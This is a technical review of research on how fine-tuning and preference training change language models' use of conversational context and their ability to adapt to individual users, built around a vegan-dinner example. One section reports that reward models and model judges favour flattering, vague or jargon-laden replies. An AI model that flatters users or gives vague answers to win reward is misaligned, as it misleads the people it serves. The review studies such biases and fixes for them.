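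Tuning seems to have changed the strength of an existing mechanism inside the models. Eight or nine of the ten attention heads that most influenced each model's answers to short claims were the same in its base and tuned versions. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the context made every model less likely to follow the false claim, by 83 percentage points for the base Gemma model. Suppressing five random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a tuned model can keep an ability but use it less.

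### Does the same defence cover facts about the user?

The case for rejecting a claim about Messi depends on how much the model has learned about him. The model has learned nothing about this user's diet and has only a general expectation about what people eat, so her own statement is much better evidence.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that 3% of users are vegan, and that vegans are a thousand times as likely as other people to say they are vegan in a chat. When a user says she is vegan, the odds that she is rise from 3:97 to about 31:1, so her statement is enough without further support. If the odds that Messi plays professional basketball start at one in a million, equally strong evidence raises them only to about one in a thousand, so the claim is still very unlikely to be true.

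Her authority doesn't cover general facts, such as whether spinach contains vitamin B12, so neither higher nor lower context reliance is always better.

Justified caution also can't explain two of the results. A user who asks for a saying that ends in "heavy" has made no false claim, so a model that writes "fonder" isn't correcting one. Llama 2's success on that task rose from 40% to 70% during SFT and then fell, as it did on the false passages. The hidden sentence about Dolores Park contradicted nothing either, yet most of the tuned models found it less reliably than their base versions did.

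These studies did not test whether a model that has become more likely to reject "Messi plays basketball" also becomes less likely to act on "I'm vegan". The worry is reasonable because people usually describe themselves in short statements without evidence. But the CURATe test, in which users stated facts such as a severe allergy, suggests otherwise, since the tuned version of Llama 3 70B did far better than the base model. A direct test would state personal facts and false public facts in equally short sentences, then compare how tuning changed the response to each. Preferences about values or style are a separate question, because a model might follow a plain fact about the user and still be hard to adapt to her tastes.

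### Training with and without supplied text

If the mix of training examples causes the loss, choosing different examples should change the result. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, used only SFT to train two versions each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One version learned from examples that included relevant supporting text, and the other learned from examples without it.

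When the test questions came with supporting text, the versions trained with such text scored 5.5 percentage points higher on average across 11 tests and did better in 28 of the 33 comparisons. The gains were larger on a test whose text contradicts known facts, where Llama 2's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 75.1%.

Attention changed in the same direction. Lee and colleagues checked which part of the input received the most attention for each token in the answers to one set of questions. In the version trained with supporting text, that text received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens, compared with 23.6% in the version trained without it. The version trained without it more often gave the most attention to its own answer so far. This resembles the simulated conversations in which models built on their own earlier mistakes, although here the team measured attention within a single answer.

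Despite this improvement, the versions trained with supporting text did worse when questions came without it, apparently because they had learned to depend on it. Among single models, training on an even mix of examples with and without text gave the best balance. Using two separate models, one for questions with text and one for questions without, did slightly better, averaging 56.7 compared with 55.6 for the best mixed model.

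That solution would be hard to apply to the vegan conversation. Software can easily detect an attached document, but nearly every conversation contains earlier messages, and only some of them matter to the next request. Lee and colleagues also placed each piece of supporting text directly before the sentence it supported, which helps the model much more than a remark about oat milk two requests earlier. They compared two tuned versions with each other, so their results show that the choice of examples matters, but not whether either version used text better than the base model.

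### What is known about preference training

Most of this evidence concerns SFT. Neither Goyal and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues used preference training. Pandere and colleagues used finished releases as their tuned models, and these had gone through further stages after SFT, so the differences in their table can't be attributed to any one stage.

Ouyang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about RLHF, and it is less favourable than their figures on invented information. During RLHF, their models fell behind GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which both require answers from a supplied passage. The earlier SFT may have caused some of the loss. The test format may also have contributed, since tuned models tend to write longer answers than such tests expect. Wang and colleagues allowed for this in their experiments by checking only whether a reply contained the right answer.

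Preference training did not have to cause this loss. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed training on ordinary text prediction into RLHF, the scores recovered somewhat, and the right amount of it could reverse the losses on both tests while reducing the reward only slightly. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores.

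## Does tuning make a model harder to adapt to a particular person?

A user can state her diet in one sentence, but many of her other preferences are harder to put into words. Suppose the vegan user has turned down a lasagne and a layered salad as too fiddly, but happily accepted a lentil soup. To suggest a good next dinner, an assistant has to infer what she likes from these few reactions and give that more weight than what most people would like.

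In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether tuned models are worse than their base models at adapting to a particular person.

### Examples that draw out a skill and examples that override a default

People who used early base models often put solved examples in the prompt, such as a few English sentences with their French translations. The examples showed the model which of its existing skills to use, rather than teaching it French, and it could then produce a translation that most people would accept. Sorensen and colleagues call this capability elicitation.

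Examples serve a different purpose when a user supplies three of her own emails and asks for a fourth in the same style. No single email is correct, and the model's default email is wrong for her. The model has to allow for many possible styles and use her emails to narrow them down. The team calls this ability in-context steerability.

To measure this, they built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many tasks, the model sees one person's answers and has to predict the next one. For example, a UK resident strongly agrees that the government should pay everyone £1,000 a month and disagrees that celebrities are good role models. In another task, an invented traveller chooses between three flights, in one case taking a $500 flight of nearly 12 hours over two faster ones that cost more than $1,200. Other tasks, such as predicting draws from a shuffled deck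 of cards, involve no particular person.

The team compared the base and official tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and kept the best one, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to explain a poor result.

The tuned model was significantly less accurate in 35 comparisons, not significantly different in 33 and more accurate in 7. (The reported total is 76, but these add up to 75, which is probably correct because three models were each tested on 25 tasks.) Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what developers tune these models for.

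Sorensen and colleagues then repeated the procedure with eight tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, where each question has a right answer. Tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons, made no significant difference in 13 and lowered it in 2. Tuned models could therefore still use examples in general, but they had more trouble when the examples had to move them away from their default.

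### Small losses in accuracy, large gains in confidence

On the five multiple-choice tasks set aside for later tests, the tuned models were less accurate than the base models in nine comparisons and more accurate in six, but the average change was almost zero. Neither kind of model adapted well to the traveller in the flight task. The base models predicted 41% to 44% of the traveller's choices and the tuned models 40% to 41%, compared with 33% for guessing.

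Tuning changed confidence much more than accuracy. On questions from the World Values Survey, the tuned Gemma predicted a person's answer almost as often as the base model (40.4% against 42.1%), but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 1.5 to 22.3 percentage points. This gap widened on all five tasks for Gemma and Qwen but narrowed on four of the five for Llama.

Misplaced confidence could harm the vegan user even if the assistant's best guess were no worse than before. An assistant that assigns 95% probability to one dinner has little reason to ask her a question first. Sorensen and colleagues similarly argue that agents should act alone only when they are justifiably confident about what the user wants.

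### Training on many people's answers

Spectrum Tuning, the team's proposed remedy, is a form of SFT that starts from the base model. Each training sequence describes a task and then gives several answers from the same source, in random order. The model learns to predict only the answers. For the first answer it sees only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over the answers people might give. For later answers it can improve its predictions by using the earlier ones, which is the skill the team wants to preserve.

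Spectrum Tuning mostly keeps the base model's ability to adapt. On tasks from sources kept out of training, the tuned models were about as accurate as the base models in 10 of 15 comparisons, more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 2. In 14 of the 15, the tuned models also gave more probability to the answers people chose.

Spectrum tuning does not produce a good assistant. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 40.7%, while Google's official version scored 80.6%. Sorensen and colleagues think that good chat replies and broad steerability may partly conflict, in which case developers might need a separate model for each.

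In a more encouraging side experiment, they applied Spectrum Tuning to the official tuned models instead of the base models and measured loss, which rises as a model gives less probability to the answer a person chose. Losses are scaled so that ordinary Spectrum Tuning, which starts from the base models, equals 1. On multiple-choice tasks, the loss was 1.19 for the base models, 2.62 for the official tuned models, and 1.08 for the tuned models after Spectrum Tuning. The tuned models could therefore recover quickly, which suggests that ordinary tuning had hidden the ability to adapt more than it had destroyed it.

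The team suggests that tuning gives models defaults too strong for examples to override, or trains them too heavily on tasks with one right answer. Another side experiment is some evidence against the second idea. When the team trained base models in the same format on ordinary test questions, steerability was nearly the same as after training on an equal amount of Spectrum Suite data. Questions with one right answer therefore don't seem to reduce steerability on their own, at least in this small amount (3,900 sequences) and when each sequence contains several examples.

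### Why these comparisons can't single out preference training

The official models had been through SFT, preference training and sometimes other stages, so Sorensen and colleagues measured the combined effect of these stages. They suggest comparing models after each one. They tested only models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones might behave differently.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares training stages, but by their effect on the variety of a model's stories. It uses OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released intermediate versions. In the 7-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced variety by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. So the stage that reduces variety more can differ between two sizes of the same model. Variety is also different from steerability, since a model that tells everyone the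 same story might still write another when a user describes what she wants.

### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues came closer to a causal test by doing the training themselves and varying its strength. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, based on six dimensions of cultural difference proposed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. One question asks whether a traveller would settle every detail of a holiday beforehand, which reflects a preference for predictability, or decide along the way, which reflects a tolerance of uncertainty. Other questions contrast collectivism with individualism. Reasonable people choose either answer, so a capable model should be able to answer from both sides.

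The team trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each dimension, making 12 copies for every setting. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.1 mini as an assistant, so its results show the effect of additional training.

All the training used multiple-choice questions, none of which told the model which side to take. The team then measured two things on new questions:

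- **Default collapse** is the share of questions on which the model picks the trained side when the prompt doesn't name one.
- **Steerability** is the share on which the model follows instructions in both directions, picking one answer when told to favour one side and the other when told to favour the opposite side.

The steering instruction was hard to miss because it described the side to take, required the model to follow it without exception, and included a warning that any other answer was wrong.

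With Llama 3.1, SFT raised default collapse from 50% to 100%. The starting figure is 50% because the team trained one copy towards each side. Steerability, the share of questions on which the model follows both instructions, fell from 88% to 0.9%. When steering failed, the model picked the trained side regardless of the instructions, so it still followed about half of them, those that matched its training.

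The effect spread to new topics. Training included no questions about work or family, yet steerability was only 1% on each of those topics. The models had apparently learned to favour one side of a value in general, not just the answers to particular questions.

### A smaller loss when models write their own replies

Because an assistant rarely answers a real user by picking A or B, Dierking and colleagues also removed the options and had the model explain its view in a few sentences. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rated each reply from 1 to 7, where 7 means full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral. The table shows the ratings of Llama 3.1's replies during SFT when the instruction opposed the training.

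| Training steps | Steerability, multiple choice | Agreement with the requested side, own words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 5.12 |

By the end of training, replies in the model's own words leaned about half as far towards the requested side as they had originally, measured from neutral, while in multiple choice the model had almost entirely stopped picking that side's answer. Testing only with multiple choice would therefore exaggerate how hard the model had become to steer in ordinary use. The smaller loss in the model's own replies still matters, because training never included replies of that kind.

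### What preference training did

DPO made the default one-sided at every training strength tested, but its effect on steerability depended on that strength, which β sets. GPT-4.1 mini's steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 but fell below 25% at β = 20. Preference training can therefore give a model a strong default while leaving it easy to redirect. For example, an assistant that suggests meat by default could still suggest chickpeas to the vegan user.

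The RLHF results were less orderly. Default collapse on multiple-choice questions rose from 52% to 92% as β rose from 5 to 1,000. Steerability fell during training at every β, and it fell faster at higher values, as would be expected if training pressure caused the loss.

In free-form replies, though, the loss depended on the length of training and hardly at all on β. If anything, the weaker settings did worse. Average agreement with the requested side fell from 6.28 to 4.31 at β = 10, where the default barely moved, but only to 5.38 at β = 1,000, so a stronger default can't explain the pattern.

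Some of these models may simply have become worse at answering. Before training, Llama put over 90% of its probability on the two answer letters. After RLHF at β = 10, it put only 13% on them, and the judge rejected 31% of its free-form replies as malformed. This doesn't explain the SFT result, because steerability was no higher than 0.9% even in the six SFT copies that still put at least 80% of their probability on the letters.

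Dierking and colleagues also varied how much the simulated judges agreed. When 75% of the training preferences favoured one side, the strongest RLHF setting produced a default collapse of 93%, about the same as with unanimous judges. With a 55% majority, it was still 70%. If three quarters of judges liked a recipe with meat, training could make that recipe a near-universal default. Most users might be happy with it, but the vegan user would need the model to depart from it.

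### Can't or won't?

A model might ignore a request to take the other side because it can't tell which answer fits that side, or because it can tell and still gives its usual answer. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate the two, they gave the model the same question and description of a side, but asked only which answer expressed that side. A model passed this recognition test on a question if it chose the correct answer for both sides.

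Recognition fell along with steerability, from 76% to 11% for Llama 3.1 under SFT. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. On a smaller group of questions, the model identified the right answer but didn't give it.

The team then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions covering both sides. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, higher than before any training, while the models still picked the trained side by default on 90% of questions. In free-form replies, agreement with the requested side also rose, to 6.63. But one copy kept its trained default on only 35% of questions, and another produced malformed text in most of its free-form replies.

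This is good evidence that a developer can restore steerability without giving up the default, but weaker evidence that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. The team points out that the recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so practice on one may transfer directly to the other. In both, the model also picks between the same two answers, so a model with a fixed habit of picking the trained side would fail both even if it still understood what the other side wanted.

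Two other results fit this simpler explanation. Before training, Llama passed the steering test on more questions than the recognition test, so it must have followed some instructions correctly without passing recognition. Near the end of training, it almost never picked the opposing side's answer, but its answers in its own words still leaned towards that side on request, so it almost certainly retained some information about that side's views.

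A smaller experiment also shows that steerability and recognition don't always fall together. Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with American survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Training on recognition still raised steerability to 66%, so it seems to help even when a loss of recognition wasn't the problem.

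### From a direct instruction to a passing remark

Dierking and colleagues' experiment shows that one-sided training can make a model harder to steer, and that SFT can do this as easily as preference training. It doesn't show how much steerability a commercial assistant has lost, because the team trained each copy three times on the same few hundred questions about a single value, always rewarding the same side. Developers train on a much wider mix of requests, including many in which an instruction changes what counts as a good reply.

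That difference may be important, because in this experiment the model could reduce its training error without reading an instruction about which side to take. Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem with supplied facts: models relied less on the context when many training replies didn't need it. Training that often rewards different answers for different users should do less harm to a model's ability to adapt to them. The quick recovery after recognition training is consistent with this, since those questions can't be answered without reading which side the prompt describes.

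In another respect the experiment was easier than real use, because the model received an explicit principle and an order to obey it immediately before the question. The vegan user mentions her diet only in passing and doesn't tell the model to act on it. A model that failed the steering test would probably also miss her remark, but one that passed might still not use the remark ten turns later. Dierking and colleagues call following a stated principle a simple version of the task and leave longer conversations to future work.

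Sorensen and colleagues' tests require the model to infer a preference from earlier choices, so they are closer to the user's reactions to the lasagne and the soup than to her statement that she is vegan. Their results are compatible with the CURATe test, in which the tuned Llama 3 70B handled stated allergies far better than the base model. Tuning may help a model act on a plain statement while making it somewhat worse at inferring unstated tastes, or merely overconfident about them.

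The "can't" failure probably doesn't explain the lemon chicken either. A current assistant would almost certainly choose chickpea curry over lemon chicken if asked which suits a vegan. The models that Feng and colleagues and Jang and colleagues tested could often answer correctly when asked about a preference and still not act on that answer in a reply, so training in recognition alone might do little for the vegan user. She needs the model to recognise which dishes suit her without being asked, and to suggest one of them.

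## What preference data and reward models reward

Preference training can push an assistant back towards suggesting lemon chicken if the rewards favour that dish strongly enough. Whether this happens depends on what the judges see and on what the reward model learns from their choices.

### How pooled judgements favour the popular answer

A typical preference dataset records a prompt, two replies and which one a rater chose, but rarely who the rater was or why they chose it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for missing information like this, which affects the rater's judgement but is never given to the reward model. In their invented example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an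 American grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms poorer ones a great deal.

With unlimited data, and with every pair of replies equally likely to be compared, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula provably ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to an alternative, averaged across all the alternatives. If there are only two replies, the one that most raters prefer ranks higher.

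The Borda count doesn't measure how strongly each person prefers an option. Suppose 97 of 100 raters prefer lemon chicken to chickpea curry by 1 point on some scale of benefit. The other three are vegan and would be 50 points worse off with the chicken. The curry is better by about half a point on average, but the chicken wins the comparisons 97 to 3.

The Bradley–Terry formula also treats individual taste as random variation. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *RLHF and IIA* with a model that recommends dinner recipes. Each recipe has a basic appeal that is the same for everyone, and each person adds a random amount to it. The formula follows if those amounts have a particular distribution and are independent from one recipe to the next. A vegan's tastes are not independent, because her reason for rejecting lemon chicken also applies to beef stew and grilled salmon. If the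 data don't record that reason, the reward model learns only from a few scattered votes against each dish.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range for lemon chicken would at least show that people disagree about it.

Pooling can explain why an assistant suggests chicken to someone who hasn't mentioned her diet. It can't fully explain why the assistant makes the same suggestion to the vegan user, because she stated her diet in the conversation. A reward model that receives the whole conversation could learn to score that suggestion lower for her.

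### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the two values of β, which are within the range Dierking and colleagues tested. Suppose 55% of raters prefer lemon chicken to chickpea curry. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two rewards differ by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Ideal preference training multiplies the starting odds of chicken against curry by exp(β × 0.20), which is about 7.4 at β = 10 and 55 at β = 20.

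If the starting model is equally likely to suggest either dish, the trained model suggests chicken 88% of the time at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20, even though only a slight majority of raters preferred it.

Now suppose the user says she is vegan, and her remark cuts the starting model's chance of suggesting chicken to 10%. The result depends on whether the reward takes account of the remark:

| Chance of suggesting chicken after training | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
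|---|---|---|---|
| User has said nothing (50% before training) | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| User is vegan (10% before), reward ignores it | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| User is vegan (10% before), reward reflects it | 8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

In the second row, training undoes most of what the starting model got right, and above β = 11 chicken becomes the more likely suggestion again. The third row assumes only that 55% of raters would choose the curry for a user who says she is vegan. Real raters would presumably favour the curry by much more, so the problem disappears if the reward model learns from such judgements. It also hardly arises when β is small.

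The example therefore holds only if her remark doesn't affect the reward. This could happen because few training conversations contain such remarks, because raters overlook them, or because the reward model doesn't learn to use them. Most of the direct evidence concerns the last possibility.

### Do reward models neglect the conversation?

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B on the human judgements in HH-RLHF. They then deleted more and more of each conversation, starting from the beginning, and checked how often the model still gave the higher score to the reply people had preferred. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full conversation and 68.5% with 90% of it deleted. It fell to 61.8% with 97% deleted, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

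Dou and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a shortcut and judged mainly by the reply. But deleting a conversation from the beginning removes the latest request last, and that request usually matters most. When they had GPT-4o mark which parts of longer conversations were relevant to judging the replies, those parts tended to come near the end. Even a reward model that used every relevant detail might therefore lose little accuracy on these data when early turns are deleted. This pattern is still concerning because a model trained on these data sees few examples in which remarks made several turns earlier matter.

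The attention measurements are also ambiguous. Between 60% and 89% of the attention went to the special tokens that mark where the text starts and ends. In six of seven groups of layers, the conversation as a whole got at least as much of the remaining attention as the reply did. The conversation therefore got little attention, but the measurements don't show that the model favoured the reply over it.

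The team also changed some conversations by hand so that a reply no longer fitted. In one, a user planning a plant-based diet asks for tips on switching. A reply about meal preparation and balanced meals scored 3.06. When the team changed the last question to ask about reducing environmental impact, the same reply still scored 2.91.

A second case is closer to the lemon chicken example. A user says that he wants a laptop mainly for work and browsing, and later asks for models suited to everyday office work. A reply listing three gaming laptops scored 1.52. When the team shortened his last message to a request for "a few more laptops" and left his earlier remark in place, the same reply scored 2.36. The model seems to have penalised the mismatch more when the latest request repeated what he needed.

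These scores are hard to interpret because only score differences between replies to the same prompt are meaningful. The team could show that the model did not account for the change only if the unsuitable reply still scored higher than a suitable one.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) collected over 20,000 examples in which the same two replies appear with different contexts, and changing the context reverses which reply is better. A reward model that ignores the context can't choose the better reply in both cases. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student writing it for a nutrition class needs facts about nutrition, while another user might care more about the effect on the food industry.

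When Dou and colleagues tested their reward model on this dataset, it switched to the right reply in only 19% of cases and kept its original choice in the rest. This is much better evidence of neglect than the deletion test, but it comes from one model, and the contexts were written descriptions of a situation, unlike the chats in the model's training data.

Pitis and colleagues had already found that other models made better judgements with added context but didn't use it fully. Their explanation separates two sources of error. Write Δ for the true difference in value between two replies, Δ̂ for the reward model's estimate, c for the user's actual situation and ĉ for the situation the model assumes. Then

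|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error that would remain even if the model had the user's situation right, and the second is the error from assuming the wrong situation. When a user says nothing about her diet, the second term may be large, and the two replies may have no single right ranking. According to the paper, raters agree on only about 65% of such comparisons, and missing context is one likely reason. Once she has said she is vegan, the second term should shrink to almost nothing if the model uses her remark as information about her situation.

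Fine-tuning on the reversed preferences improved a reward model with 7 billion parameters, which then judged replies in context better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B on the datasets tested. Developers can therefore reduce the weakness in the first term with suitable data.

Dou and colleagues tried a different fix, adding a term to the training objective that rewards attention to the relevant parts of the conversation. Average accuracy on other datasets rose only from 58.8% to 60.7%. The difference was larger in RLHF, where GPT-4o rated replies from a model trained with the new reward model as more helpful in 38% of comparisons and replies from one trained with the standard reward model as more helpful in 22%, with the rest tied.

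### Newer reward models do react to the user

Newer evidence suggests that reward models use at least some context. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that four of five models ranked a sentence that followed from the context above an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs. But that is an easy distinction. Lemon chicken and chickpea curry are both relevant to a request for dinner, so a model could pass this test and still overlook the user's diet.

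Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that the scores from a current reward model, Skywork, change even with details that should make no difference. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned, and labelled whether that difference mattered to the task. Skywork gave the same reply a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The increase was larger for replies that a model had originally written for such a prompt.

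Raising every reply's score equally would not affect training, but some replies' scores rise more than others, so the reward model's preference between two replies depends partly on who is asking. Standard reinforcement learning improved replies overall but widened the quality gap between groups.

The vegan user needs a reward model whose scores depend on her diet when she asks for dinner but not when she asks for an email to her landlord. The older results suggest that some reward models' scores change too little with relevant details, and Demir and colleagues show one whose scores change with irrelevant ones. None of these tests used a detail that the user had mentioned in passing two requests earlier.

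### Length, vagueness and other surface features

A reward model can give weight to the user's diet and still score the wrong reply higher if it gives too much weight to something else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward models and language-model judges favour five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite replies, strengthening one feature while changing the rest of the content as little as possible. For each feature, they compared the models' choices on 100 questions with the majority choice of three people.

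Across all the features, the models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases. The four reward models disagreed with people most on vagueness and jargon, more than half the time. Both the reward models and people strongly favoured lists, so they disagreed only about 15% of the time there. The reward models chose the flattering reply about as often as people did, roughly 50% of the time, while the language-model judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

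The reward models' training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one reply had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The models seem to have exaggerated such patterns. On the rewritten replies, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

Most of these features needn't lead an assistant to recommend lemon chicken to a vegan. If a reward model favours long replies with lists, the assistant can learn to write long vegan recipes with lists. Vagueness does limit personalisation, because a reply with no specific suggestion can't be fitted closely to anyone. Advice to combine "a good source of protein with seasonal vegetables" would suit nearly every user but help few of them. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on single-message conversations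 that asked about language-processing research. Their results make it plausible that reward models favour vague recommendations over personal ones, but don't show it directly.

The reward can also discourage the question that would reveal a user's diet, as the counts of questions in UltraFeedback suggest.

When reward models were trained on extra pairs in which the reply with the unwanted feature was rejected, their disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose slightly for lists and flattery because the models overcorrected. Researchers are still working on such fixes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) deals with biases towards length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts only the final layer of a reward model to correct for features such as length,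 confidence and sycophancy.

Raters may also prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research by Zhang and colleagues in which people favoured replies to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. More data wouldn't remove this bias, because the reward model would be accurately learning what raters prefer. Language models used as judges may have a similar preference, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that further training barely strengthens it, even as the models' own writing becomes more predictable.

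A taste for likely text could either help or harm the vegan user, depending on what the text is likely given. Suppose the reward for a reply is α·log π_base(y|x), where α sets the strength of the bias. Ideal training then makes the new probabilities proportional to

π_base(y|x)^(1+αβ).

This makes the model's most likely replies even more likely. If the starting model has taken her remark into account and gives chicken a 10% chance, the odds of chicken are 1:9. With αβ = 1, they fall to 1:81, or about a 1% chance. But if raters favour what is familiar to people in general, regardless of her remark, the same bias pushes the model towards chicken.

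### Reward models for particular users

One response to pooling is a personalised reward model, which receives information about the user along with the prompt and the reply. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models predict individual preferences, using 2,830 questions from different people. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that addressed the points the user cared about and another that avoided them. Human annotators scored the first kind at least 4.8 out of 5 on those points and the second kind below 1.5, but scored both above 4 on general quality.

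The best reward model was also Gemini 3 Flash, which picked the right reply between 72.4% and 75.9% of the time, depending on the topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so between 67.3% and 73.6% of the time. In the main test, the models received no information about the user, so these scores are not evidence that reward models neglect what users tell them. The models could do better than chance only where the user wanted what most people want, or where the first reply was better in general. Annotators rated the first kind of reply slightly more helpful.

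The standard reward models became less accurate when given ten of the user's past questions. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. When Qwen2.5 32B received the user's actual criteria, its preferences matched the human ratings on 97.5% of pairs. This suggests that the main difficulty is using a person's history to work out what they want. A plain statement such as "I'm vegan" avoids much of that difficulty.

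In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether personalised reward models learn from a user's past choices. They gave each model four earlier comparisons, with the user's chosen and rejected replies labelled, and had it score two new replies. They swapped some of the labels without changing the text, and kept only cases where the swap implied that the user would prefer the other new reply.

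The models changed their prediction in only 14.05% of these cases. Telling them to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. The rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on another. For the user who accepted a lentil soup and rejected a lasagne, these models would often make the same prediction if she had accepted the lasagne and rejected the soup.

The models did make some use of the examples. On one dataset, adding the examples raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, but its accuracy on new data reached only 53.3%, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned shortcuts, such as recognising which questions appeared in a user's history.

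That low accuracy also makes the label test harder to interpret. The team measured changes only where the original prediction was correct, and a model that is right 53% of the time must be right mostly by luck. We therefore can't tell from the test how a more capable reward model would respond to swapped labels, only that these models had learned little about the users. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and the users were simulated.

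The team's fix uses the labelled comparisons to temporarily change some of the model's weights for each user. By design, reversing all the labels reverses the update's effect on the gap between two new replies. With this method, predictions changed in 77.81% of cases, and accuracy on the same dataset rose from 53.3% to 75.4%. Both improvements suggest that a user's past choices can guide a reward model if it is designed so that it has to use them.

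### Does a more accurate reward model produce better replies?

Accuracy depends only on which of two replies gets the higher score, whereas preference training also depends on the size of the gap. If a reward model scores chickpea curry 0.01 above lemon chicken, it gets the pair right, but at β = 10 that gap changes the odds by only about 10%. A reward model that is accurate on the test pairs can also be wrong about the assistant's own replies, which may be unlike any in the test.

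Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, measured how much this matters for reward-guided decoding, which leaves the assistant's weights unchanged. As the assistant writes, software adds the personalised reward to the log-probability of each likely next token and picks the token with the highest total. This takes less compute than training a separate assistant for every user.

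The team first checked whether these combined scores ranked a user's preferred reply above the rejected one. On summaries of Reddit posts, the methods' ranking by reward-model accuracy only weakly matched their ranking on this check, with a rank correlation between 0.08 and 0.31 (1 would mean identical rankings). One method's reward model was 76.8% accurate, but its combined scores favored the preferred reply only 50% to 55% of the time. Another method's accuracy fell only from 82.6% to about 81%.

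They then tested the assistant's writing by having it write titles for researchers' abstracts and comparing these with the titles the researchers had chosen. Methods whose reward models differed by 20 points in accuracy produced titles of almost the same quality. For assistants with at least 3 billion parameters, putting examples of the user's preferences in the prompt worked better than any personalised reward model.

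Reward-guided decoding may be partly to blame, since it scores unfinished replies and many reward models learn only from complete ones. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by having reward models choose among 16 complete replies and using them to train a small assistant with PPO. They conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts the quality of the resulting replies. The rank correlations were higher than those for two older benchmarks, but still only 0.26 for choosing replies and 0.37 for PPO. With just six reward models, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

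## Training that rewards attention to the particular user

If preference training leads assistants to neglect users because it rewards the wrong replies, rewarding better ones should help, even with the same training algorithm. The most informative experiments keep the model, the algorithm and the candidate replies the same, and change only which reply is rewarded. If the model then serves users better, the algorithm was not the obstacle. That result still wouldn't show which stage of the original training caused the failure.

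### Letting the next turn decide which reply is better

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) ran an experiment close to this ideal in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspected that judges undervalue clarifying questions because judges see only the conversation so far. At that point a complete answer looks better than a question, even if the answer rests on a wrong guess about what the user meant.

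Their method therefore judges a clarifying question only after one more exchange. Suppose five people ask the same question about football, three meaning soccer and two meaning American football. For each candidate clarifying question, a simulated version of each person replies, and the model then answers. The question's score is the share of people who get the answer they expected. A direct answer about soccer scores 60%, while a good clarifying question can score 100%. If the two tie, the method prefers the direct answer.

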